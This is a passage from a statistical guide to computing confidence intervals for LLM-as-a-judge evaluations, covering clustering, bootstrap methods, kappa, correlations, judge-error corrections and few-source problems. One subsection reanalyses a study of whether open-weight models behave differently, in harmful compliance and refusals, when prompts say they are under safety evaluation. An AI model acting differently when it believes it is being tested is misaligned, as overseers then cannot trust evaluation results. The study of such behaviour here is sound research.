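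The right weighting depends on why some sources have more rows. If the row counts reflect how people will use the judge, row weighting fits. For example, a company might draw its test from a log in which some documents generate many more requests than others, and want to know how often the judge is right on a typical request. If the row counts only reflect how researchers built the test, source weighting usually makes more sense.

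The multilingual benchmark of Mikhailov and colleagues is an example of the second kind. If the annotators rejected no comparisons, the 20 translated instructions would make up 57% of a row-weighted average but only 16% of a source-weighted one. The difference comes from which instructions the researchers chose to translate and has no obvious connection with how often people would ask a judge about them.

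If accuracy is unrelated to the number of rows per question, both averages estimate the same value, and the choice between them affects only precision. In the earlier example, a judge has 80% agreement on 600 rows, where 90 questions have two rows each and ten have 42 each.

| ρ | Half-width, rows weighted equally | Half-width, sources weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |
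| 0.3 | 10.0 points | 6.2 points |

Weighting every row equally is most precise when rows are independent, but weighting every question equally works better at ρ = 0.3.

But an analyst usually can't be sure that accuracy and row count are unrelated. Questions with many answers might be unusually popular or hard to answer well. Choosing the weighting for its narrower interval could therefore change the quantity being estimated. It is safer to choose the weighting before seeing the results and to state which one each score uses. Ding (2026) does this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, a study with 5,300 results on 394 test questions. The study weights results equally when averaging accuracy, and questions equally when calculating the share that a model always gets confidently wrong.

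### Formula or bootstrap

Miller argues that formulas are enough to compute confidence intervals for average scores. The central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws are roughly normally distributed, applies to any test with many questions and scores of finite variance. Miller therefore calls bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". Clustering alone does not make bootstrapping necessary, because the clustered standard error already accounts for it.

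Indeed partly agrees, but recommends the bootstrap to anyone who wants a single method for everything. It argues mainly that the same code works when the metric or the data collection changes, whereas a formula may need a new derivation. It also notes that quantities such as cost and response time often have skewed distributions, for which the normal approximation can be poor.

Indeed's own comparison found almost no difference between the formula and the cluster bootstrap for averages of yes-or-no results. With 200 inputs and five runs each, the formula's intervals had 94.7% coverage and an average width of 5.94 points, while the bootstrap's had 95.2% coverage and an average width of 5.92 points. A refinement called BCa, which adjusts the bootstrap's percentiles for bias and skew, made no measurable difference.

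Neither method is reliable with few sources. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations with one result per item. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that clustered intervals based on the normal approximation had too little coverage on small tests.

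For the average of a judge's verdicts, the formula is the better default. It gives the same answer every time, a reader can check it by hand, and the *G*/(*G* − 1) correction and the t multiplier, which the percentile bootstrap leaves out, are easy to add. The bootstrap is more useful when rows overlap in complicated ways, as in the comparisons of weak and strong research papers described earlier, or when the statistic is not an average.

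Computing both intervals is also an easy way to check the code. With 100 or more sources of similar size, the two intervals for an average should be nearly the same. If they aren't, the analyst may have resampled rows instead of sources, dropped the duplicate copies of sources drawn more than once, or used different weights in the two calculations.

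## Intervals for kappa, correlations, F1 and corrected averages

Many studies score a judge with Cohen's kappa, F1 or a rank correlation. Each of these statistics combines several quantities from the whole data set rather than averaging a score over rows. The cluster bootstrap works for all of them, as long as the analyst recomputes the complete statistic on each redraw.

### Kappa and F1

Suppose each of Judge A's 40 verdicts passes or fails an answer that a human also passed or failed. The table splits the 28 agreements and 12 disagreements into four kinds.

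| Question | Both pass | Both fail | Only the judge passes | Only the human passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **All** | **20** | **8** | **8** | **4** |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

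kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge passes 70% of the answers and the human passes 60%. Two raters who passed answers at random at those rates would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54. Judge A's kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or 0.35.

*Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that the human also passed, here 20/28, or 71%. *Recall* is the share of the human's passes that the judge also passed, here 20/24, or 83%. *F1* is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 40/52, or 0.77.

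The counts have to be added up across questions before computing kappa. Averaging a separate kappa for each question would not work because both raters passed everything on questions 1 and 2, so chance agreement there is 1 and kappa is zero divided by zero. In the earlier example redraw, which left out question 7 and picked question 10 twice, the four counts become 19, 6, 10 and 5. Kappa falls to 0.18 and F1 to 0.72.

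Chance agreement also changes between redraws, so the code has to recompute it for each one. Fixing it at 0.54 would give Judge A's kappa a source-level standard error of 0.240 instead of the correct 0.212.

An alternative is the *delta method*, a formula that approximates a statistic by a sum of contributions from single rows. For F1, a row that both raters pass contributes 2 × (1 − 0.77), a disagreement contributes −0.77, and a row that both fail contributes nothing. The rest is calculated as for an average, except that the divisor is 52 instead of the number of rows. The results below use the usual correction for ten sources and the t multiplier.

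| Statistic | Value | Row-level standard error | Source-level standard error | Row-level interval | Source-level interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.150 | 0.212 | 0.05 to 0.64 | −0.13 to 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.64 to 0.90 | 0.55 to 0.99 |

A kappa of zero means no agreement beyond chance. The row-level interval for kappa excludes zero, but the source-level interval includes it. The design effect is about 2.0 for kappa and 2.3 for F1.

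Clustered intervals for kappa are still unusual. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), a study of models that predict people's survey answers, reports one for a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on an ordered scale more than small ones. The study resamples respondents because each person answered several questions.

### Precision and recall in nested data

Precision and recall are ordinary proportions, but precision uses only the answers that the judge passed, and recall uses only those that the human passed. If the category of interest is rare, even a large data set may contain few relevant rows, and these may come from only a few sources.

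Anglin tested intervals for such proportions on simulated texts grouped by author. The population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's chance of being right averaged 90% but varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which gives a within-person correlation of about 0.1. Each simulated study drew between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

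With about 30 texts per person, a standard interval that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. To correct it, Anglin replaced the number of texts in the formula with

effective sample size × (1.96 / t)²,

where t is the t multiplier for the number of people minus one. With 20 people, this raised coverage to 94.7%.

For 400 texts and a true value of 90%, the interval's half-width is about 3 points if the texts are treated as independent. At a correlation of 0.1, Anglin's correction widens it to 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. Part of the increase at 50 texts per person comes from a larger t multiplier, because the 400 texts then come from only eight people.

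These simulations of grouped texts cover one proportion at a time, such as accuracy, precision or recall. Anglin tested F1 only on independent texts, with 10% of them in the category of interest. In samples of 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary text to each of the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) before resampling brought coverage close to 95% in almost every case.

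For grouped data, Anglin proposes adding an imaginary person with one text of each kind. For Judge A, this would add an eleventh question and lower F1 from 0.77 to 0.75. The proposal is sensible, but the coverage of the resulting interval for F1 on grouped data is unknown.

### Pooled and within-source correlation

When judges and humans give scores instead of pass or fail labels, researchers often report a correlation. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the judge puts the answers in the same order as the human and −1 if it puts them in the reverse order. A row's rank depends on all the other rows, so the ranks also have to be recomputed on every redraw.

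Some recent studies still redraw rows. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with human scores on 300 answers, three for each of 100 questions, and redrew single answers to get its intervals. The Pearson correlations were 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B (interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B (0.178 to 0.491). Redrawing questions could make the intervals at most about √3 times as wide, which would put the lower ends near 0.05 and 0.06. Both correlations would still be positive, though possibly very weak.

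Redrawing questions corrects the width of the interval, but it doesn't determine which correlation to compute. A *pooled correlation* puts all the rows together, so it mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. In this invented case the two point in opposite directions:

| Question | Human scores for three answers | Judge's scores for the same answers |
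|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8, 9, 10 | 10, 9, 8 |
| Medium | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Hard | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

The judge ranks the answers backwards on every question, so each within-question correlation is −1. But the pooled correlation is +0.8, whether we compute it from scores or from ranks, because the judge correctly gives higher scores on the easier questions.

The pooled correlation can also be much lower than the within-question correlation. If the judge scored the three answers to every question 1, 2 and 3, ranking them in the same order as the human, the within-question correlation would be 1 but the pooled Pearson correlation would be only 0.32.

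Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, give the formula that connects these quantities. If *B* is the share of a score's variance that lies between sources, then

pooled = between × √(*B*human × *B*judge) + within × √((1 − *B*human)(1 − *B*judge)),

where "between" is the correlation of the source averages. In the table, 90% of the variance in both sets of scores is between questions, so the pooled correlation is 1 × 0.9 + (−1) × 0.1, or 0.8. For rank correlations, the authors found that a similar formula holds approximately.

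Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ greatly in real data. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The pooled correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.30. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. By the formula above, these differences account for about 0.41 of the pooled 0.47.

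This matters if the judge has to pick the best answer to a prompt. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, and achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have given. A pooled correlation can still be useful when the judge's scores are averaged over many prompts to measure a model's overall quality.

A within-source correlation can be calculated by computing a correlation for each source and averaging the results, or by subtracting each source's average from its scores and computing one correlation from all the deviations. The first method works poorly when sources have few rows. With two rows, a source's correlation can only be +1 or −1, and it is undefined if the judge gives both the same score. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs of similar answers to one prompt, so the first method could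 discard many prompts. The second method keeps them but gives more weight to sources whose scores vary more. It is usually the better choice when judge data has only a few answers per question.

### Averages corrected for judge error

When a judge is used to score a model, its mistakes can bias the result. Let *p* be the share of answers that the judge passes, *q*1 its chance of passing a correct answer, and *q*0 its chance of failing an incorrect one. If the true share of correct answers is θ, then

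*p* = θ × *q*1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − *q*0).

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (*p* + *q*0 − 1) / (*q*0 + *q*1 − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For example, if *q*1 = 0.9, *q*0 = 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of answers, the formula gives a true accuracy of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Such a judge overestimates accuracies below 75% and underestimates those above.

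An analyst has to estimate *q*1 and *q*0 from answers that humans have labelled, so the corrected score has two sources of error. For *n* scored answers and a labelled set with *m*1 correct and *m*0 incorrect answers, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*0(1 − *q*0)/*m*0 + θ² × *q*1(1 − *q*1)/*m*1] / (*q*0 + *q*1 − 1)².

All three terms in the numerator assume independent rows. Suppose the scored set has 2,000 answers, ten to each of 200 questions, and the labelled set has five correct and five incorrect answers to each of 20 other questions. With the rates above and a within-source correlation of 0.3 in each term, the half-width depends on which sets the analyst clusters:

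| Sets clustered by question | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9.6 points |
| Scored set only | 11.3 points |
| Both | 14.9 points |

Clustering only the large scored set would miss most of the problem, because the small labelled set contributes about 79% of the variance in the last row. These figures use the multiplier 1.96, which is slightly too small for 20 labelled questions.

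They also leave out a possible correlation between the estimates of *q*1 and *q*0. If the judge is unusually lenient on one question, it passes more of that question's correct and incorrect answers, which raises *q*1 and lowers *q*0. Both changes push the corrected score down, so the interval should be wider still. The bootstrap accounts for this if it keeps all of a question's labelled answers together.

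How to redraw the two sets depends on whether they share sources:

- If they have no sources in common, redraw the scored sources and the labelled sources separately, then calculate *p*, *q*1, *q*0 and the corrected score from the two redraws.
- If every source is in both sets, redraw the sources once. Each drawn source brings along both its scored and its labelled rows.
- If only some of the scored sources have labels, redraw the sources with labels and those without as two groups. Each redraw then has the original number of labelled sources, and a source's scored and labelled rows still stay together.

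Redrawing shared sources separately for *p* and for the estimated error rates will usually make the interval too wide. A question on which the judge is lenient affects both, and the correction partly cancels the two effects, but separate redraws lose that cancellation.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, redraws two sets of MMLU-Pro questions separately, which is appropriate because no question is in both. One judge graded each test answer five times, and Fiedler averaged those runs before redrawing questions. The study has one answer per question from each model and does not cover other kinds of dependence between test inputs.

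The correction can be very unstable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, *q*0 + *q*1 − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. The correction divides any error in *p* by J, so a J of 0.1 multiplies the error by ten.

Judge A's labels give *q*1 = 0.83, *q*0 = 0.50 and a J of 0.33. In the redraw with two copies of question 10, J falls to 0.17. If the judge passed 70% of a new set of answers, the corrected score would be 60% with the original labels and 45% with the redrawn ones. Some redraws of ten questions will have a J of zero or less, for which the correction makes no sense. Discarding those redraws would make the result look more certain than it is, and having many of them suggests that the labels can't support a correction.

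Fiedler found such a case with biology questions. For answers by the model Gemma 3 12B, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. When Fiedler took the judge's error rates from another model's answers, the interval was 0% to 44%. It missed Gemma's true accuracy of 77% because the judge's error rates differed between the two models.

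### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to combine many judge verdicts with a few human labels. It uses the labelled rows to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average, then adjusts the judge's average on the other rows. A refined version, PPI++, estimates the score as

human average on labelled rows + λ × (judge average on unlabelled rows − judge average on labelled rows).

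The weight λ is chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. It is close to zero when the judge's verdicts give little information about the human labels, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels in that case.

The cluster version treats conversations or other sources as the independent draws. *Clustered data*, a guide to the Python library glide, simulates 8,000 chatbot turns in 800 conversations, where 10% of turns truly contain a hallucination. Human annotators label all 330 turns in 40 randomly chosen conversations, and the judge labels all 8,000.

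| Data used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3.9% | 3.2% to 4.5% |
| Humans only | 8.3% | 4.2% to 12.3% |
| Both, with cluster PPI++ | 8.4% | 4.8% to 12.1% |

The judge's interval is narrow but wrong. The combined interval, which the guide also describes as narrow, is only about 10% narrower than the one from human labels alone. In this example, adding 7,670 judge verdicts narrows the interval about as much as adding 75 human-labelled turns would.

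The glide version requires annotators to label whole conversations. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, also allow sources in which only some rows have labels. Their standard error is calculated the same way as the one for an average, with the number of labelled rows as the divisor. Each source's total combines the deviations of its human labels with λ times the deviations of its predictions, which count with opposite signs in labelled and unlabelled rows.

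Broska and Howes tested the method on Japanese television news, with face-recognition software in place of the judge. They estimated the share of 67,062 video frames, taken from 2,266 broadcasts, that showed the prime minister. The software's errors had a correlation of 0.50 within a broadcast. Intervals that treated frames as independent contained the true share in only 25% to 54% of simulated studies. The cluster version's intervals contained it in 93% to 95% of studies in every setting but one. In that setting, where only 5% of broadcasts (about 113) had labels, the figure was 88%.

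Spreading the labels across broadcasts also made the estimate more precise. With 5% of frames labelled, labelling whole broadcasts instead of individually chosen frames nearly doubled the typical error. Labelling whole conversations may still be practical, since an annotator often has to read the conversation anyway.

PPI++ is usually the safer of the two corrections when the labelled answers come from the same model and the same kind of questions as the scored ones. In Fiedler's biology case, where the Rogan–Gladen interval covered every possible accuracy, PPI++ gave an interval of 76% to 86% from the same labels, and the true accuracy was 77%. The Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the labelled and scored sets contain different shares of correct answers. Lee and colleagues show that it then remains unbiased if *q*1 and *q*0 are the same in both sets, whereas prediction-powered inference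 can become biased.

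## When there are few sources

A judge evaluation can have thousands of rows but very few sources, especially at the upper levels of clustering. *JudgeSense* has eight vendors at most, and the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 repositories. With so few sources, the usual source-level interval tends to be too narrow, and adding rows from the same sources doesn't fix this.

### Why the standard error comes out too small

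One reason, already seen with Judge A, is that the formula measures deviations from the sample's own average. The factor *G*/(*G* − 1) corrects for this when every source has the same number of rows.

The other reason is that the formula estimates a variance from only *G* numbers, one total per source. If the source averages follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard error is typically off by about 23% with ten sources and by 10% with 50. These errors lower coverage on average, because an interval that is 23% too narrow loses more coverage than one that is 23% too wide gains. The t multiplier compensates by widening every interval.

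The table shows how often an interval labelled 95% contains the true value when all sources have the same number of rows. The first three columns of percentages apply when source averages are normally distributed. The last column applies to a judge that gets every verdict right on 90% of questions and every verdict wrong on the other 10%.

| Sources | 1.96, no correction | 1.96 with *G*/(*G* − 1) | t multiplier with *G*/(*G* − 1) | The same t interval, all-or-nothing judge |
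|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 95% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 95% | 65% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% | 95% | 88% |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

None of these percentages depends on the number of rows per source.

The two corrections solve the problem completely in the normal case, but they fail badly for the all-or-nothing judge. With ten questions, such a judge makes no errors in 35% of samples. Its standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100% and no multiplier can widen it. Real judges are rarely this extreme, but the problem exists to some degree whenever accuracy is high and errors are concentrated in a few sources.

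### Sources of unequal size

The factor *G*/(*G* − 1) applies the same correction to every source. A source with many rows pulls the overall average towards its own average, so its measured deviation is too small. Bias-reduced variance estimators instead correct each source according to its share of the rows.

For an average, the calculation starts from each source's total deviation, as before. If *h* is the source's share of all rows, there are two versions:

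- CV2 divides each total by √(1 − *h*), then squares and adds the results and divides by *n*².
- CV3 divides each total by 1 − *h*, then does the same and multiplies the result by (*G* − 1)/*G*.

Neither version needs the additional factor *G*/(*G* − 1). CV3 is the same as the *jackknife*, which leaves out one source at a time, recomputes the average, adds up the squared changes and multiplies the sum by (*G* − 1)/*G*.

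With four verdicts on every question, CV2 and CV3 both give Judge A the same standard error as before, 0.111. In the earlier variation with 24 wrong verdicts on question 10, the standard error is 0.214 with the usual formula, 0.255 with CV2 and 0.306 with CV3. Leaving out just question 10 raises the average accuracy from 47% to 78%. With the CV3 standard error and the t multiplier, the interval covers every possible accuracy, which is reasonable when one question supplies 40% of the rows.

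According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, simulations suggest that CV3 usually gives the most reliable tests, although it is sometimes too cautious. Another approach keeps CV2 or CV3 and estimates the degrees of freedom for the t multiplier from the data. The estimate can be far below *G* − 1 when sources are very unequal.

### The rule of thumb of 50 clusters

Researchers often want to know how many clusters they need for the usual formula to be safe. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warned that standard tests can produce too many false positives with 5 to 30 clusters. Didenko and colleagues cite a guide by Cameron and Miller (2015) for a minimum of about 50. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

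MacKinnon and colleagues reject any such threshold, saying there is "no magic number". They write that the usual formula with the t multiplier can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Its reliability depends most on how similar the clusters are, particularly in size. In one simulation they cite, a single cluster contained half of all the observations. The false-positive rate of a 5% test rose as the researchers added clusters, and approached 50% with 201.

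Their experiment shows how little can be learned from the count alone. They took survey data on American teenagers and added an invented law, which applied in randomly chosen states from a random year onwards. The law had no effect, so a 5% test should wrongly detect one 5% of the time. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of several set-ups, clustering either by the 51 states (including Washington, DC) or by the nine census regions.

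| Method | False positives, 51 states | False positives, 9 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual clustered formula with t | 7.0% to 10.0% | 7.3% to 9.1% |
| CV3 with t | 4.9% to 6.6% | 4.5% to 5.5% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 4.6% to 5.8% | 4.9% to 6.8% |

Ignoring the clusters gave false positives 42% to 62% of the time. The usual formula did no better with 51 states than with nine regions, because the states vary much more in size. The largest state has at least five times as many teenagers as the median state, while the largest region has less than four times as many as the smallest. Both alternatives gave false positives close to 5% of the time with only nine clusters.

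These tests concern the effect of a law in a regression, which is harder to estimate than an average from sources of equal size. The warning about size still applies to judge benchmarks. In the earlier example of 100 questions, ten questions supplied 70% of the rows, so the row-weighted average behaves more like one from ten or twenty questions than from 100. Very small sources do little harm. *Cluster-Robust Inference* gives the example of 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones, which an analyst can think of as 25 clusters. Five large clusters and 15 tiny ones are effectively only five.

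### The wild cluster bootstrap

The *wild cluster bootstrap* keeps every source in every round and randomly reverses the direction of its deviations. For an average, it works like this:

1. Pick a candidate for the true average, such as 50%.
2. Calculate how far each row is from the candidate, and the t statistic of the real data, which is the distance of the observed average from the candidate divided by the clustered standard error.
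3. Toss a coin for each source. On tails, reverse the sign of all its deviations together.
4. Recompute the t statistic from the altered data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the t statistic, ignoring its sign, is at least as large as the real one.
6. Repeat everything for other candidates. The 95% interval consists of all candidates with a p-value above 5%.

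Judge A has ten questions, so the coins can fall in only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and we can try them all. For a candidate of 50%, the real t statistic is 1.81, and 160 of the 1,024 ways give one at least as large, so the p-value is 0.16, compared with 0.10 from the t distribution. Testing every candidate gives an interval from 44% to 94%, almost the same as the 45% to 95% from the formula.

Yes-or-no verdicts often produce exact ties, which can make the p-value ambiguous. For the 50% candidate, 96 of the 160 arrangements give exactly the same t statistic as the real data. The formula in *Cluster-Robust Inference* counts only larger values, which would lower the p-value to 0.06. The endpoints of Judge A's interval are the same whether or not ties are counted.

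The method works better than the ordinary cluster bootstrap partly because the source sizes stay the same in every round. Using the t statistic instead of the average also helps, because it allows for a different standard error in each round. Cameron and colleagues found that bootstrapping t statistics could reduce false-positive rates from 10% to the intended 5%. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for almost all regressions with clustered data, preferably with at least 9,999 rounds. Their advice is relevant here because an average is the simplest regression. An analyst can't apply the steps above directly to kappa or F1.

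With five sources, flipping a coin for each source's sign gives only 32 possible arrangements. The real data and their mirror image, with every sign reversed, always count towards the p-value, so it can't be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%. The test therefore can't reject any candidate value at the 5% level, and the interval is unbounded. A common solution is to replace the coin flip with a random choice from six multipliers (±√0.5, ±1 and ±√1.5), which gives 7,776 combinations for five sources. This allows more finely spaced p-values, but the result still depends on only five source totals.

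### Bayesian hierarchical intervals

A *Bayesian hierarchical model* handles few sources by making assumptions about how they vary. The one in Bowyer and colleagues has two levels. The judge's accuracy on each source is a random draw from a beta distribution whose average, θ, is the overall accuracy we want. The rows from a source are then independent, each with that source's chance of being right. A second number, *d*, controls how much accuracy varies between sources, and the within-source correlation is

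ρ = 1/(1 + *d*).

The analyst also needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of θ and *d* are plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform distribution for θ and an exponential distribution with an average of 1 for *d*. The computation is short:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from the prior.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed number of correct rows in every source, and multiply these probabilities together.
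3. Redraw 10,000 values of θ from the list, choosing each in proportion to its product from step 2.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The result is a *credible interval*, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right. For Judge A it runs from about 45% to 84%. The t interval has nearly the same lower end but extends to 95%. The Bayesian interval is narrower because the model adds information that the ten averages don't contain. It also can't extend past 100%, and it doesn't shrink to a single point when every verdict is right.

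Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered Bayesian interval on simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 rows. They drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 data sets of each size for each value. They compared the interval with the clustered formula with a normal multiplier, the bootstrap, and several intervals that ignored the clusters. Only the clustered Bayesian interval had the right coverage at every size.

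The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from the same model and prior that the method assumed. An exact Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage by construction. Coverage also stayed close to the target with other distributions and fixed values for θ, but those checks varied the judge's accuracy and not how strongly its rows cluster.

That is a strong assumption about clustering. Under this prior, ρ averages about 0.6, with only a 10% chance of being below 0.3 and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. Zhu's checklist judge had an estimated ρ of 0.03, which this prior practically rules out. With few sources, the data can't outweigh the prior, so the interval for such a judge would probably be too wide. A uniform prior on ρ would be more neutral.

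The simulation also left out the remedies from econometrics: the clustered formula with the *G*/(*G* − 1) factor and a t multiplier, CV3, and the wild cluster bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian methods for such clustered data. Their result shows that the uncorrected formula fails on small clustered data sets, but not that a Bayesian model is the only solution. The corrected formulas would have had better coverage, though probably still too little in many of these data sets, because strong clustering and accuracies close to 0% or 100% are common under this prior. The t interval can fail in those conditions, as it does for the all-or-nothing judge.

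When average accuracy is moderate and the sources are similar in size, the t interval is simpler and needs no prior. A hierarchical model is better when accuracy is close to 100% or some sources have no errors.

### Twenty items and a rare outcome

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* shows what can happen when a study has few sources and a rare outcome. The study tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. It used 20 items, with 42 responses per item from each model. One analysis compared OLMo 3 before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It tested whether this training changed the effect of evaluation wording on harmful compliance, meaning responses that provide the harmful information requested.

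The clustered formula gave an effect of −0.99 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.44 and a p-value of 0.025. The researchers also resampled the 20 items 1,000 times, refitting the model and computing a t statistic each time. This studentized bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.18. For refusals, which were much more common, the two methods gave similar p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

The difference arises because there were so few harmful responses. Only 48 of the trained model's 840 responses were harmful. These came from eight of the 20 items, with 29 from a single item that about 36% of redraws leave out. Some redraws contain so few harmful responses that the standard error becomes unstable, and in 26 of the 1,000 redraws the statistical model couldn't be fitted.

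The researchers attribute the 0.18 to these unstable standard errors and keep 0.025 as their main result. They note that 99.5% of the successful refits gave a negative effect. A Bayesian model with a separate baseline for each item also gave an interval of −1.80 to −0.51, though they acknowledge their approximation makes it too narrow.

Their explanation is plausible, but the formula is not a reliable alternative here. The 0.025 assumes a normal distribution, and a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.04. Both methods also depend heavily on one item. The share of negative refits is less reassuring than it looks because it excludes the 26 failed redraws, which make up 2.6% of the total, about as much as one tail of a 95% interval. The data suggest a direction but don't establish the effect. Refitting the model without the dominant item would show how much the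 result depends on it.

### What to report with 5, 10, 20 and 50 sources

The table below gives two guides to how precisely a study can measure accuracy. The half-widths assume that accuracy varies between sources as much as it does for Judge A, with a standard deviation of 35 points. The last column gives a lower limit on accuracy for a judge that gets every verdict in the sample right. If the true share of sources without any errors is *q*, a sample of *G* sources has no errors with probability *q*ᴳ. Setting this probability to 2.5% and solving for *q* gives a limit that is safe however strongly the rows are correlated.

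| Sources | t multiplier | Half-width of the 95% interval | Lower limit if every verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 43 points | 48% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 25 points | 69% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 16 points | 83% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 10 points | 93% |

With five sources, it is most useful to report the five averages and state that the result describes only those sources. An interval for new sources will usually be too wide to be useful, and will be narrow only if the five averages happen to be similar or the prior is strong. Arawjo's Python package evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff based loosely on simulations. Because the items are meant to be independent, the equivalent here is 15 sources.

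Ten sources can support a t interval for an average, with the wild cluster bootstrap as a check, but only large effects will be clear. Judge A's 70%, for example, is not clearly above 50%. With so few sources, kappa, F1 and other statistics that depend on a subset of the rows are best reported only as descriptive statistics, because their intervals are even less reliable than the interval for an average.

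With 20 sources, the t interval for an average becomes reasonably informative if the sources are similar in size and accuracy is not close to 100%. For a rare outcome, the number of sources in which it occurs matters more than the total number of sources. The OLMo comparison had 20 items, but the trained model gave harmful responses on only eight of them.

With 50 sources of similar size, the t multiplier is close to 1.96 and the methods usually give nearly the same interval for an average. CV3 is still worth computing if a few sources supply much of the data. High accuracy also remains a problem. The t interval for the all-or-nothing judge still had only 88% coverage with 50 sources, so a hierarchical model is safer for a judge like that.

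## Comparing judges or models on the same sources

Ten questions are too few to tell whether Judge A does better than chance, but they might be enough to tell whether it does better than another judge scored on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both judges' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation that widens a single judge's interval. Using the same questions for both judges can therefore narrow the interval for their difference, even though having several rows per question can widen the interval for each judge.

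### Judge A and Judge B

Judge B is a second invented judge, with four verdicts on each of the same ten questions.

| Question | Judge A agrees | Judge B agrees | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 25 points |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25 points |
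| 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| **All** | **70%** | **65%** | **5 points** |

The source-level standard error is 0.111 for Judge A and 0.107 for Judge B. If each judge had its own set of ten questions, the two errors would be independent and their variances would add. The standard error of the difference would then be √(0.111² + 0.107²), or 0.154, and its 95% interval would run from about −27 to 37 points.

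Because the questions are the same, we can treat the ten differences in the last column as the data. Their standard deviation is 10.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 10.5/√10, or 3.3 points (0.033). With the t multiplier of 2.26, the paired interval runs from −2.5 to 12.5 points, which is less than a quarter as wide as the unpaired interval. If the judges scored separate sets of questions, each would need about 210 questions to get the same standard error.

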